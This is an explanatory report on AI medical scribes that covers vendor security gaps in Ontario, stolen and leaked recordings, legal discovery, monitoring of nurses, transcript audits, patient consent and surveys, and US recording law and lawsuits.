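The Auditor General of Ontario found that 11 of the 20 approved vendors had submitted no third-party audit report or security certification. A common example is the SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. Five vendors had also submitted no threat risk or privacy impact assessments, which look for weaknesses in a system and ways it could expose personal information.

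All 20 vendors declared that they had the necessary documents, and Supply Ontario, the procurement agency, mostly accepted their word. It also accepted their statements that they stored and processed the data in Canada. When a vendor sent a SOC 2 report, evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and noted any exceptions, but they did not check whether it covered the risks of AI.

Security counted for little in the scoring. A SOC 2 report was worth 20 of the 530 points, and the two assessments together were worth 10. The approved vendors averaged 7 points for the report and 3 for the assessments. As with accuracy, a vendor could score zero on security and still be approved.

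A missing report means that doctors who chose from the list were relying on a check that nobody had fully carried out. It doesn't prove that a product is insecure, and the rules let bidders give a date for supplying the documents later. Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Toronto family doctors who use scribes, consider this finding more important than the errors in the notes, which got most of the press coverage. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, they add that the Investigative Journalism Foundation caught one approved vendor using testimonials from doctors who didn't exist. A buyer should be reluctant to take that company's word on security.

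The auditor recommended that Supply Ontario collect security reports from every scribe vendor each year and have someone review the exceptions in them.

### Stolen and misdirected recordings

The closest known case to a hack of a scribe vendor is the theft of data from Lena Health, a Texas company whose AI platform coordinates patients' care. In December 2025, a hacker exploited a flaw that the company hadn't patched in time, though a patch was available, and copied data from its cloud storage, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Starr Insurance Discloses Ransomware Attack*. The breach affected up to 3,651 patients, and the stolen files included names, dates of birth, medical record numbers and recordings of phone calls in which patients discussed their health.

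A hospital with a well-protected network can still lose recordings if someone steals them from the vendor that holds them. Most of the stolen data reportedly came from patients of one client, Houston Methodist Hospital.

Recordings can also leak without a hack. In June 2020 Roy Glover, a user of the GP app Babylon Health, found he could access footage of about 50 other patients' consultations in the app's replay section. The company confirmed that he and two other users had been given access by mistake, Medical Device Network reported.

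No theft from a scribe vendor has been confirmed, which is only mildly reassuring because scribes became common recently and companies can take months to discover and announce a breach. The largest vendors are also attractive targets. Abridge expects to record more than 100 million conversations in 2026, according to Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*. If it kept each one for 30 days, it would hold about eight million at once.

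Some clinicians want recordings deleted sooner. Lisa Whelan, a social worker at a pain clinic run by the US health system Kaiser Permanente, likes Abridge's drafts and uses the transcripts when she finishes her notes, but would like the recording destroyed once the note is complete. Kaiser told Proof News that it keeps scribe data for "a limited period" and did not say how long. Another Kaiser social worker, Jess Metzinger, doesn't think saving five minutes is worth the risk of a breach.

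### Who is allowed to listen

Wendy Charles, who teaches health informatics at the University of Denver, warns in HealthTech's *From a Patient Perspective, Governance Is Crucial for Ambient Listening Tools* (2026) that internal quality teams may listen to recordings to check that the notes are accurate. Patients may not expect anyone outside their care team to listen.

Early versions of some scribes routinely sent the recording to another company, whose staff reviewed the draft note. Newer versions skip that step, but someone still has to investigate when a clinician reports a bad note. Nobody seems to publish how many recordings vendors' staff open, so it is hard to tell whether this happens to one visit in a thousand or one in a million. Access logs would show how often it happens, and a hospital could ask for them in its contract.

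Checking a note's accuracy at least serves the patient, but complaints are sharper when a company uses the conversations for its own benefit. In a class action, the plaintiffs allege that Dayton Children's Hospital let Abridge take recordings off site and use them to improve its products (Van Alstin, in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). Arrangements may differ between hospitals, since Kaiser says Abridge doesn't train its models on Kaiser patients' data.

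A similar dispute arose before AI scribes. In 2020, former employees of Talkspace, a US company that offers therapy by text message, alleged that it mined clients' transcripts for marketing, according to *Former Talkspace employees claim mobile therapy company mines transcripts for marketing purposes* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### Recordings as evidence

In a later case, Jennifer Kamrass, a nurse practitioner in Kansas, sued her employer after losing her job when she was nine months pregnant. The employer subpoenaed her Talkspace therapy transcripts and used them against her in court, the reporter Annie Gilbertson told the podcast Crisis Now. The transcripts contained every word she had typed to her therapist about her marriage, money and self-esteem, according to Proof News' *Woman’s Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court*. Her therapist was shocked at how much the employer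 had.

Kamrass typed those messages herself, but a therapist who uses a scribe creates a comparable transcript of spoken sessions. Linda Michaels of the Psychotherapy Action Network told Proof News that in traditional therapy, the therapist might write only a few sentences about the client's progress. A court could still demand those sentences, but they would reveal far less than a transcript.

No publicly reported case seems to have been decided by an ambient scribe's recording yet. Malpractice suits are the most obvious place where that could happen. The malpractice insurer ProAssurance warns doctors in *Always On* that a complete recording, if the system keeps one, will "undoubtedly" be subject to discovery, the US court process in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Even a small mismatch between the note and the audio could damage the doctor's credibility.

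Suppose a patient sues, saying she told her doctor about chest pain, and the note doesn't mention it. The audio could win her case if it has her describing the pain, or clear the doctor if it has her saying no when asked about it. Hippo Education's *Medical Malpractice and AI Scribing Apps* makes the same point, that the audio can either challenge or support the clinician's documentation.

If a patient sues, either side may struggle to get the recording. Hospitals often delete it long before the suit, and many never receive the audio from the vendor, according to IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025). A Washington judge ruled in August 2026 that a patient had no right to a copy under the state's medical records law. In that case, the American Medical Association and two state groups argued that recordings should be protected from discovery, like a doctor's handwritten notes (Henry,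 in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*). Such protection could hurt a wrongly accused doctor as well as an injured patient.

Recordings could also matter in cases unrelated to the quality of care. Nicole Alvarez, a policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, lists employment, child custody, immigration and security clearances as areas where mental health information can hurt a patient (The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026)). In a criminal case, police might seek a recording under a court order, a possibility Charles also raises.

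Suppose a father in a custody dispute tells his therapist, "Some nights I shut myself in the garage because I can't stand the noise they make." The therapist recognises an exhausted parent who has found a safe way to calm down, and writes "parenting stress, discussed coping strategies". The father's exact words would be much more useful to the other parent's lawyer, particularly if the court heard them without the rest of the session.

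Patients in mental health care are among the most exposed if recordings leak or are misused, because their sessions can last nearly an hour and what they say is often sensitive and easy to take out of context. Patients who talk about drug use, violence at home or their immigration status in an ordinary clinic face a similar risk, as do the relatives they mention.

Speech recognition tends to be less accurate for dialects and for languages that are scarce in its training data. If a transcript wrongly records that a patient who speaks one of these admitted to something, the patient can't easily prove the mistake once the hospital has deleted the audio.

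### Monitoring nurses and therapists

Even without a lawsuit, the recordings could harm clinicians if employers use them to judge performance. There seems to be no public case of a hospital disciplining someone over a scribe's recording, but Kaiser nurses who answer patients' calls have described working under this kind of monitoring.

In *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), seven current and former nurses told The Markup that managers routinely criticised nurses who spent more than 15 minutes on a call, and that call time affected nurses' monthly scores. Kaiser denies using average call time to assess performance and says its tools support quality assurance under human oversight.

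Nurses said that in summer 2024 Kaiser began testing an AI tool meant to assess empathy and tone in the voices of nurses and patients. One said it "would grade us wrong all the time". Nurses signed a petition demanding more transparency and respect for patients' privacy, and the test ended that November, though union representatives heard that managers might bring it back. Kaiser wouldn't answer The Markup's questions about the tool, including whether patients knew about it.

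Debru Carthan, a union representative at Kaiser, worries that such a tool could discriminate against nurses from different cultures. The concern is reasonable because software trained on other speakers may classify a calm voice as cold even when a patient finds it reassuring.

Monitoring can also change how nurses treat patients. One nurse took a call from an elderly woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer. The nurse wanted to comfort her but held back, fearing a lower score and a reprimand. The nurse said she had also stopped using humour with patients because she knew Kaiser was recording the calls. A tool meant to encourage empathy could therefore discourage it if nurses are afraid of going off script.

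This testimony comes from a few nurses, some of them union officials, during a contract dispute. CalMatters, which publishes The Markup, asked California's regulator in 2024 for complaints about Kaiser's call times and got none. Wider evidence about the effect on staff comes from a 2023 survey of call centres in four countries. Workers whose employers used AI for management or monitoring had less time between calls and were more likely to feel emotionally drained. Nearly half of respondents said AI tools made their jobs more stressful.

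Scribes have also come up in disciplinary disputes at Kaiser. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker and union steward, represents colleagues whom managers investigate for late notes. She told The Markup that these managers often recommend the scribe Abridge to save time and avoid further discipline, which she considers coercive. Kaiser says that scribes are optional for both clinicians and patients. Even if they are optional, a therapist at risk of losing a job may not feel free to refuse one.

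Marcucci-Morris and other members of her union's bargaining committee have asked Kaiser how it protects the data. She says managers told them only that Kaiser complied with the law, and declined to show evidence. In March 2026, Kaiser's mental health workers and nurses in Northern California held a one-day strike over AI. Some therapists fear that Kaiser will use the time saved by scribes as a reason to give therapists more patients.

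### Should hospitals audit care from transcripts?

Some doctors want hospitals to examine clinicians' conversations more often because it could make care safer. In *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026) propose using scribe transcripts for clinical audit, which compares the care patients received with criteria set in advance.

Auditors currently rely on notes, billing codes, patients' outcomes and discussions between colleagues, which rarely show what options a doctor offered or what the patient wanted. A urologist might write "discussed options, patient chose surgery" in the notes. The transcript could show whether the urologist spent ten minutes on the alternatives or mentioned them in half a sentence. Misrai and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of care is unnecessary or of low value, though the figure varies widely with the setting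 and the definition. They suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that patients would have a better reason to agree to a recording if it helped protect them from such care.

Misrai and colleagues recognise that the same audit could become workplace surveillance, and propose these safeguards:

- **Independent auditors.** A peer-review panel or similar body runs the audit, not the clinician's managers. A small hospital that can't manage this should at least separate the roles and declare conflicts of interest.
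- **Sampling.** Auditors choose visits at random within different levels of clinical risk, and also review certain serious events.
- **Fair criteria.** They judge each visit by the guideline in force that day. They can also answer "insufficient information", since a doctor may have had a good reason that nobody said aloud.
- **A right to contest.** Clinicians can review and challenge a finding before anyone records it, and can appeal afterwards.
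- **Separation from discipline.** Managers can't use audit data to assess or punish staff. Any exception requires due process, and the patient's consent form must mention it.
- **Protection for patients.** The hospital deletes the audio after a short period for checking the transcript, and replaces names with codes. Patients can refuse without any effect on their care.

These safeguards address many of the Kaiser nurses' complaints. A nurse could challenge a score before it counted, and a long call to a dying patient would not automatically count against her. Misrai and colleagues expect that an audit tool an employer uses to evaluate clinicians would probably qualify as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which would add duties such as human oversight and monitoring.

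Keeping audits separate from discipline is the hardest safeguard to guarantee, because the hospital pays the auditors, holds the transcripts and employs the clinicians. If an audit finds that a surgeon has repeatedly misled patients about risks, managers can't responsibly ignore it, so some findings must be able to lead to discipline. Clinicians will reasonably want to know how serious a finding must be before that happens. Ontario's experience with vendors also suggests that someone outside the hospital should check that it keeps its promises.

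A promise not to use transcripts for discipline doesn't bind a court. The rules on when lawyers can demand transcripts differ between jurisdictions, so Misrai and colleagues say hospitals need to clarify the local rules before they start using AI scribes.

Even a fair audit could change how doctors talk. Misrai and colleagues warn that fear of scrutiny could encourage defensive, "performative" speech. For example, a doctor might recite every alternative to surgery to satisfy an auditor while the patient stops listening, so the transcript would look better even though the patient understood less.

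The paper argues for a policy but doesn't test whether audits make patients safer. Its main direct evidence is a pilot by the same team, which suggests the process is feasible in everyday practice. A stronger study would randomly assign clinics to start audits at different times, then compare unnecessary procedures, patients' understanding of their options and staff stress. It would also need to report transcription errors by language and accent, since an auditor could otherwise blame a clinician for a sentence the software mistranscribed.

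## What are patients told, and does it change what they say?

Patients can weigh the risks of a recording only if they know it exists and where it goes. Clinicians who ask permission usually describe the scribe in a few sentences, and nearly all their patients agree. In a New York survey, about a third fewer people said they would agree when the description included more detail. About half said they would be more likely to censor themselves when talking about illegal activity. But respondents were predicting their own behavior, and nobody seems to have measured how much patients hold back in real visits.

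### How clinics ask

Some patients sign a consent form for the AI scribe, and others are not told about it at all. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) reviewed health care organisations' public documents and found that clinicians most often ask for consent aloud at the visit. Written forms are the next most common method. Vendors mostly leave the process to the hospital. In an article published by The Markup, Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress said that some patients may agree without noticing, because the permission can be a line in their intake paperwork.

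NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows clinicians in England to rely on implied consent when they use a scribe for the patient's own care, so patients don't have to explicitly agree. Clinicians still have to tell patients about the scribe at the start of each interaction and can't use it if the patient objects, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes*.

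Many British GPs didn't ask patients for consent before that guidance came out in April 2026. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports an August 2025 survey in which 89 of the 141 scribe users routinely asked. One GP cited notices around the practice and on the consulting room desks. Another never asked because "it is just a scribing tool", no different from a Dictaphone for referral letters. That comparison is weak because a scribe, unlike a Dictaphone, also records the patient's words.

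In April 2026 YouGov polled 4,039 adults for the patient watchdog Healthwatch England, which published the results in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). Of the 2,795 who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% weren't aware of a scribe being used. Many of those appointments probably didn't involve one, so the figure can't show how often clinicians fail to mention it. But some patients who sent Healthwatch their stories had found out afterwards that a scribe was used. One said the surgery's website mentioned a right to opt out, but nobody raised it at the appointment.

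In a 2026 survey of Americans aged 50 and over, six in ten didn't know whether their health care providers used AI, and 19% believed they did (AARP's *Artificial intelligence usage by health care providers*).

Telling patients doesn't guarantee that they understand. One person told Healthwatch that their father had expected to talk to a different doctor, when in fact a device would be taking notes.

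### What a recommended script leaves out

The California Telehealth Resource Center's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026) includes a script that takes about half a minute to read aloud. The clinician tells the patient that "a secure AI tool that listens to our conversation" will draft a note, and that this involves an audio recording. The clinician then promises to review the note, says that refusing won't affect the patient's care that day, and asks for permission.

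The script is better than a poster, which is insufficient in California according to the guide. The script makes clear that the patient can refuse, and it ends with a real question. But it doesn't mention that an outside company handles the recording, where the recording goes, how long anyone keeps it, or whether the company may keep a de-identified copy.

The script's statement that "the recording is not used for your care beyond documentation" could also mislead patients. Someone listening quickly could take it as a promise about every use, but it covers only the patient's care. A vendor could still use the data to improve its product if its contract allowed that. If the scribe also suggests billing codes, the patient won't learn that from the script.

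Other scripts are less accurate. The sample wording in *Patient perspective on AI scribes* (Baum, 2026) tells patients that the AI records only the medical details they discuss, but the AI also records small talk.

Clinicians often can't fill these gaps. Several Kaiser Permanente therapists told reporters that their consent process doesn't cover how long Kaiser stores recordings or who can open them, partly because Kaiser hasn't told the therapists. A Toronto family doctor interviewed by Huang and colleagues didn't feel able to fully answer questions about data storage from patients with mental or sexual health concerns.

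Kaiser told the reporters that it stores recordings for no more than 14 days and doesn't use the data to train AI models, which a therapist could explain to a patient in one sentence.

### Survey answers and real decisions

Lawrence and colleagues studied a scribe pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York in 2024. They observed and interviewed 18 clinicians. They also used Dscout, a commercial research app, to find 103 NYU Langone patients who said they had already had a visit with a scribe. Each patient received $30 for an hour-long survey about those visits and hypothetical scenarios.

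After a basic description of the technology, 84 of the 103 patients (81.6%) said they would agree to its use. When the description also covered the AI features, data storage and corporate involvement, only 57 (55.3%) did. The paper uses the word "consented", but the patients were responding to sample wording in a survey, and no real visit depended on their answers.

The drop is large, but the study can't show which detail caused it. The same people answered both versions, so some may have reacted to the contrast between them. They were also an unusual group, with an average age of 37 and more than four in five holding a college degree. Even so, 61 of the 103 didn't want their data shared with the vendor, which suggests the company's role mattered to many of them.

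Patients at a fracture clinic in Watford, England, were more hesitant. For *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (2026), Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller gave a questionnaire to 55 people in the waiting room, and 54 answered the questions about AI. Just under half said they would be likely to opt in to a scribe, and only six said they understood the technology very well.

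Refusals are much rarer in real visits. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation at Kaiser Permanente in California, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused when clinics used standard notices such as signs or a spoken explanation. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a small palliative medicine pilot, two trainee doctors got consent in all 21 cases where they went ahead.

| Source | Who answered | Result | Type of evidence |
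|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and colleagues, basic description | 103 patients | 82% would agree | Stated intention |
| Lawrence and colleagues, detailed description | The same 103 patients | 55% would agree | Stated intention |
| Kathiramalai and colleagues | 54 patients | 48% likely to opt in | Stated intention |
| Kaiser evaluation | Patients in more than 2.5 million uses | Under 0.5% refused | Actual choices |
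| Palliative medicine pilot | 21 cases | All agreed | Actual choices |
| *Ambient AI in primary care* | 89 GPs who routinely asked | 79 said that 10% of patients or fewer refused | Doctors' estimates of actual choices |

Some of this gap reflects patients' trust in their doctors. A patient may dislike the idea of an AI company and still be happy to help a familiar doctor. But patients in real visits have also typically heard something closer to the brief description, and they have to answer the doctor in person. Clinicians may avoid asking the people most likely to refuse. Some at NYU said they relied on a "gut feeling" about who wouldn't like the scribe. A refusal rate below 1% therefore shows that the request rarely causes trouble, not that patients know what they have agreed to.

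Some patients also have doubts later. A reader quoted in NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026) had said yes when the doctor asked, but wrote, "in hindsight I feel a little freaked out".

### What larger surveys found

In early 2024, before it introduced a scribe, the University of California, Davis, emailed a survey to 9,171 people who had visited its primary care clinics in the past year, and 1,893 completed it (Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues, in *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*). Asked how a scribe would affect their visits, 48% were positive, 33% neutral and 19% negative.

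In their comments, patients hoped that doctors would look at them instead of the keyboard. Of 1,330 comments about concerns, 39% were about accuracy and 15% about privacy. The survey's introduction probably affected that ranking. It said that a device like a phone would listen, that the doctor would review the notes and that the clinic would tell patients about the device, but it didn't mention a vendor or storage.

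The people who replied were also older and more often White than the clinics' patients as a whole. About 87% were over 50, compared with about 45% of all patients, and 69% were White, compared with 37%. The email went out only in English. Patients aged 18 to 30 were more negative than older ones, but only 64 of them replied. In the Watford clinic, the over-60s were the most likely to want no AI at all, so it's unclear from these surveys which age group is more wary.

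Patients who have had visits with a scribe tend to like it. *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes* surveyed more than 2,000 patients after such visits in 2025, and most found the scribe helpful and wanted it used again. Most respondents were 70 or older, the response rate is unknown, and the survey had no questions about privacy. It also couldn't include anyone who had refused a scribe. In Singapore, 24 of the 39 patients whom Tan and Heng surveyed would recommend the scribe to other doctors.

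In the Healthwatch poll of the British public, 38% supported the government's plan to introduce scribes across the health service and 37% opposed it, but strong opponents (21%) outnumbered strong supporters (11%). Most respondents (81%) wanted clinicians to tell them about a scribe and ask for consent. Another 11% didn't want to give consent each time but wanted the option to refuse.

In Healthwatch's YouGov poll, about 63% said that information on how their data is used would make them more comfortable, whereas patients in the New York survey became less willing when they got such information. The poll respondents only had to imagine an explanation and may have pictured a reassuring one, while the New York patients read actual details, including a company's involvement. An explanation will reassure patients only if they like what they learn, so a hospital with a weak contract can't expect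 better communication to solve the problem.

### Do patients hold back?

In March 2026, HTN's *Ambient AI study shows patients likely to self-censor* reported that patients would hold back on mental and sexual health. The article describes the July 2025 paper by Lawrence and colleagues, so it adds no new evidence. It also reports that patients' comfort rose from 74.9% to 81.6% once they had basic information, but these figures don't show a rise. In the paper, 74.8% were comfortable with a scribe and 81.6% would agree to one.

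The survey asked the 103 patients how a scribe would affect what they said in different situations. Sixty-five (63.1%) said they would behave no differently in a routine physical examination. But 36 (35.0%) said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health, 42 (40.8%) about sexual health and 53 (51.5%) about illicit activity. Eighty wanted to know whether talking about illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks.

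Other surveys had similar results. In the Healthwatch poll, 48% were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 29% were comfortable with one for sexual health, 28% for mental health and 23% for domestic abuse. In the Watford survey, 16 of 54 patients said they would be less open about their concerns, while 24 disagreed.

All these people were predicting their own behaviour, and they may be wrong. Someone who expects to be guarded may forget about the phone on the desk once the conversation starts, and someone who expects to talk freely may hesitate over an embarrassing detail.

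There are few reports from real visits, and most come from clinicians. Seven of the 17 Toronto doctors described patients whose openness seemed to depend on the scribe. One patient agreed to it and later asked the doctor to turn it off. Another didn't want a sensitive problem recorded, even though his doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought he was more bothered by someone else forming an opinion of him than by the data.

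Clinicians can also be too pessimistic about how patients will react to a scribe. In *Determinants of AI Scribe Adoption in Allied Health* (allied health includes professions such as physiotherapy and dietetics), one clinician feared that patients with eating disorders wouldn't speak openly, and at first chose carefully which patients to ask about using it. The scribe turned out not to be a barrier. Another Toronto doctor said that patients with mental health problems felt more heard now that the doctor had stopped typing.

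None of these clinicians could know what a patient decided not to mention, and written notes can't show it either. In the Massachusetts study, scribes' notes had higher symptom scores, which makes it less likely that many patients were holding back. But a scribe also records more of what patients do say, so the notes could get fuller even if some patients said less.

A trial could test whether scribes change what patients say. Researchers could recruit patients willing to use a scribe, turn it on for a random half with their knowledge, and privately ask everyone afterwards whether they had left anything out. The trial would miss patients who refuse scribes, but it would collect reports of what people did instead of predictions of what they would do.

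Not telling patients about the scribe would keep them from censoring themselves, but it would damage their trust. One patient who hadn't known about the AI told Healthwatch, "I certainly would not have shared some of what I did."

### Therapy, wards and families

Recording matters more in therapy because talking is the treatment. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) quotes an online post from someone who had declined to sign a consent form for recording their conversations with a therapist because it made them uncomfortable. Adriana Webb, a Kaiser social worker in Los Angeles, said many of her patients don't even want a diagnosis such as HIV in their charts. Asking to record could itself harm a few patients. One clinician in the allied health study avoids the scribe with patients whose delusions involve listening devices.

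Some doctors also don't ask about using the scribe in sensitive visits, to spare patients the stress. One in Toronto usually doesn't mention it at a very sensitive appointment if the patient has never had a visit with it before. This is kind, and harmless as long as the scribe stays off, but satisfaction surveys and refusal rates may then leave out the visits where a recording would worry patients most.

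Junior doctors whom Bracken and colleagues interviewed after simulated ward rounds pointed out that some patients with dementia or delirium can't consent. A delirious patient may be able to decide in the morning but not at night, so consent on admission may not be enough. One doctor expected rounds to be awkward when only some patients agree. The team would still need an ordinary way to write notes for the others, and would have to remember to stop recording at their beds.

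The surveys questioned adults, so children are largely missing from this evidence. Parents often speak for a young child and would normally consent to a recording. Consent is harder with teenagers. Suppose a mother agrees to the scribe and then leaves the room so that her 15-year-old daughter can talk privately about contraception. The daughter may not know that the scribe is still recording or whether her mother could ask for the transcript. The doctor should ask the daughter for her own consent or switch the scribe off.

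The scribe also records relatives and friends who are in the room. The California guide tells clinicians to get everyone's consent, including from people who join by phone or video. Clinicians can easily forget to ask a relative who arrives late, and if she objects, the patient may have to choose between using the scribe and having her stay.

An interpreter adds another voice to the recording and also has to translate the request for consent. If the clinician can't explain in English where the data goes, the patient won't get a better explanation through an interpreter. The scribe may also work less well, since 31% of the British GPs who used one saw more errors when the patient's first language wasn't English. At NYU, a patient with a heavy accent asked whether the scribe would understand him. The doctor didn't know, so he or she left it off. Lawrence and colleagues surveyed only English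 speakers, so their results don't show what patients who need an interpreter would want.

### Saying no to a doctor

"Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one NYU physician asked. A patient may need a prescription or referral from the person making the request, and may worry about seeming difficult.

Gerke and Simon show how this could happen with their hypothetical patient who uses cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms. The patient refuses the scribe on the consent form before the visit. At the clinic, a medical assistant says that most patients consent. The doctor then explains that they rely on the technology and asks whether the patient has a specific concern. The patient gives in, gets the routine screening orders, and never asks about the drugs, though they may be causing new symptoms. Both staff members treated agreement as normal and left the patient to justify a refusal,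 though neither made a threat.

Ilana Marcucci-Morris, the Kaiser social worker, sees a similar problem in how clinicians present the scribe. Patients often hear that it will reduce their doctor's burnout and give the doctor more time with family. Those benefits may well be real, but they go mostly to the doctor, and patients who hear about them may feel guilty about refusing.

Even a refusal that the doctor respects can be uncomfortable. Ligia Pacheco, another Kaiser social worker, was a patient when her doctor told her, without asking, that the scribe would be on. She refused and the doctor stopped the recording, but seemed uneasy afterwards. Pacheco later changed doctors. Patients with few doctors nearby, or whose insurance covers only some of them, can't change doctors as easily.

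One NYU patient suggested that a receptionist ask for permission to record, so that nobody has to refuse the doctor directly. A physician there thought it best to ask when pressing the record button, because anything else "feels sneaky somehow". A clinic could ask both times.

### How much should clinicians explain?

The case for a short request rests partly on a basic scribe's modest role. It drafts a note that a clinician checks, and the patient may get more eye contact. Gerke and Simon think US informed consent doctrine, which concerns treatments and their risks, probably doesn't require doctors to disclose a scribe, though recording laws may. Clinics also rely on many outside companies, including their EHR supplier, without asking patients about each one.

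The practical objection to telling patients more is that it takes time. One doctor at a rural walk-in clinic told Huang and colleagues that explaining the scribe to a new patient took two to five minutes of a 10 to 15 minute visit, far more than a scribe saves on a typical note. Long explanations can also put people off for poor reasons. A patient might hear "AI" and "company", picture a chatbot making the diagnosis, and turn down something that would have helped.

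The case for a fuller explanation is that the details change people's decisions. In the New York survey, 99 of the 103 patients said that how the audio is used was important or very important to their choice, and 101 said the same about who has access to it. If 27 fewer people agree when they hear such details, the short explanation leaves out something that matters to them. The comparison with the EHR is also weak, because a recording holds much more than a chart.

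This second argument is stronger, but it doesn't require a five-minute speech. Lawrence and colleagues recommend informing patients before the visit, for example through their online accounts, and briefly confirming their consent in the room. Patients could agree to a scribe for routine visits but not for mental health assessments. The hospital would keep this consent separate from its general treatment form.

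Patients seem to want that order too. At UC Davis, 43% preferred to hear about the scribe when they made the appointment, and 32% when they reached the examination room. A participant in the focus groups for *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* wanted to learn about the process, think about it and then decide. Gerke and Simon suggest a short video that covers the privacy risks as well as the benefits. Many people won't watch it or read the message, so the spoken request still needs to include the main facts.

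Three sentences would add most of the missing details to the California script: "An outside company makes the note. It deletes the recording after 30 days but may keep a copy without your name. You can ask me to stop at any time." They take about 12 seconds to say. The details would vary by hospital, and clinicians should know them before asking for consent.

Clinicians should also tell patients what happens if they refuse to be recorded. If the clinician records a spoken recap instead, as Microsoft suggests, the vendor still receives an account of the visit. That may not bother a patient who objects only to being recorded, but it would bother one who doesn't want an AI company to have the information.

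Some critics want patients to refuse scribes altogether. Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026) make this case in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, published on 4 December 2026 by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank. They argue that a clinician's review doesn't guarantee accuracy, that saving time isn't the same as improving access to care, and that scribes could deepen inequality and serve commercial interests at the expense of privacy.

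Their point about review is well supported, since doctors in the message experiment missed most of the planted errors. Their point about access is also fair, because the largest US study found only about half an extra visit a week per clinician. Their privacy argument depends more on the hospital's contract with the vendor. Patients face much less privacy risk at a hospital that bans secondary use and deletes recordings within days than at one that lets the vendor keep de-identified transcripts indefinitely.

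Patients who refuse scribes at every visit would also give up benefits that many patients notice, such as a doctor who looks at them while they talk. A patient who trusts the clinic has little reason to refuse when the visit is about a sore knee. Someone who wants to discuss drug use, abuse at home or their immigration status has a much stronger reason, and can ask the doctor to switch the scribe off for that part of the visit. Healthwatch wants clinicians to respect such requests, but patients can only make them if they know the scribe is there.

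## What does the law require?

Whether a US clinician needs a patient's permission to record a visit depends mainly on the state. In most states the clinician's own agreement is enough, but others require everyone in the conversation to agree. Patients have filed at least four lawsuits over ambient scribes since November 2025, and no court seems to have decided any of them yet. Patients in England can ask for a copy of the recording while it exists. Canadian regulators expect a clinic to justify recording the whole visit.

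### Why HIPAA isn't enough

HIPAA mainly governs what providers and their vendors do with patient information. It doesn't require a patient's authorization for uses such as treatment, so a clinic could comply with HIPAA without asking anyone's permission to record.

HIPAA leaves stricter state privacy laws in force. In *Compliance Considerations and Practical Guidance for Deploying AI Scribes in Healthcare* (2026), the law firm Thompson Coburn points out that state eavesdropping statutes, which legislators wrote with tapped phones and hidden microphones in mind, also apply to scribes. The California Telehealth Resource Center warns the state's clinics that complying with HIPAA is not enough.

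Most of these statutes follow one of two rules. Under one-party consent, anyone who takes part in a conversation may record it, so the clinician's agreement is enough. The federal Wiretap Act also uses this rule, unless the recording is made to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Under all-party consent, the patient and anyone else taking part in the conversation, such as the patient's husband, must also agree.

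In an analysis of the legal exposure from recorded consultations, Anderson and colleagues count 34 states with one-party consent rules and 16 with all-party or mixed rules. In Oregon, a mixed state, one person's consent is enough to record a phone call, but someone recording a face-to-face conversation generally has to tell everyone present.

Video visits complicate this, because the doctor and patient may be in different states. In 2006 the California Supreme Court applied the state's all-party rule to calls between Californians and a brokerage in Georgia, where one party's consent was enough. A clinic that treats patients in several states is safest if it follows the strictest rule.

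In California, a patient can claim $5,000 for each violation, or three times the actual damage if that is more. Clinicians with a scribe in the study of five academic centres saw about 27 patients a week. If one of them forgot to ask for consent all week, and each visit counted as a violation, the clinic could owe about $135,000, compared with the roughly $2,000 a year in extra revenue that the scribe brought in per clinician.

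### The lawsuits over scribes

The table lists the four suits over scribes and one that raises similar questions about an AI phone service at a dental clinic. The allegations are the plaintiffs' accounts.

| Case | Allegation | Defendant's response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare, California, November 2025 | Sharp recorded a physical examination without consent | Declined to comment on the suit | No ruling reported |
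| Washington v. Sutter Health, California, April 2026 | Sutter and MemorialCare recorded visits and sent them to Abridge without informed consent | None reported | No ruling reported |
| Class action over Allegheny Health Network, Pennsylvania, reported November 2026 | Use of Abridge broke the state's wiretapping law | None reported | No ruling reported |
| Class action against Dayton Children's Hospital, Ohio, reported November 2026 | Abridge took recordings off site and used them to improve its products | Strongly disputes the allegations | No ruling reported |
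| Lisota v. Heartland Dental, Illinois, 2025 | An AI phone service listened to patients' calls without consent | The Wiretap Act exempts the service | Dismissed in January and July 2026 |

Jose Saucedo's suit is a proposed class action, so he wants to represent other patients as well (Gamble 2025, *Patient Sues Sharp Healthcare Over Unauthorized AI Recording Violations*). He alleges that nobody told him about the scribe at a routine physical in July 2025. According to Glacis' *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, he found out by reading the notes in his medical record. The clinic allegedly apologised but told him that the audio would stay on the vendor's servers for about 30 days and that the clinic couldn't delete it sooner.

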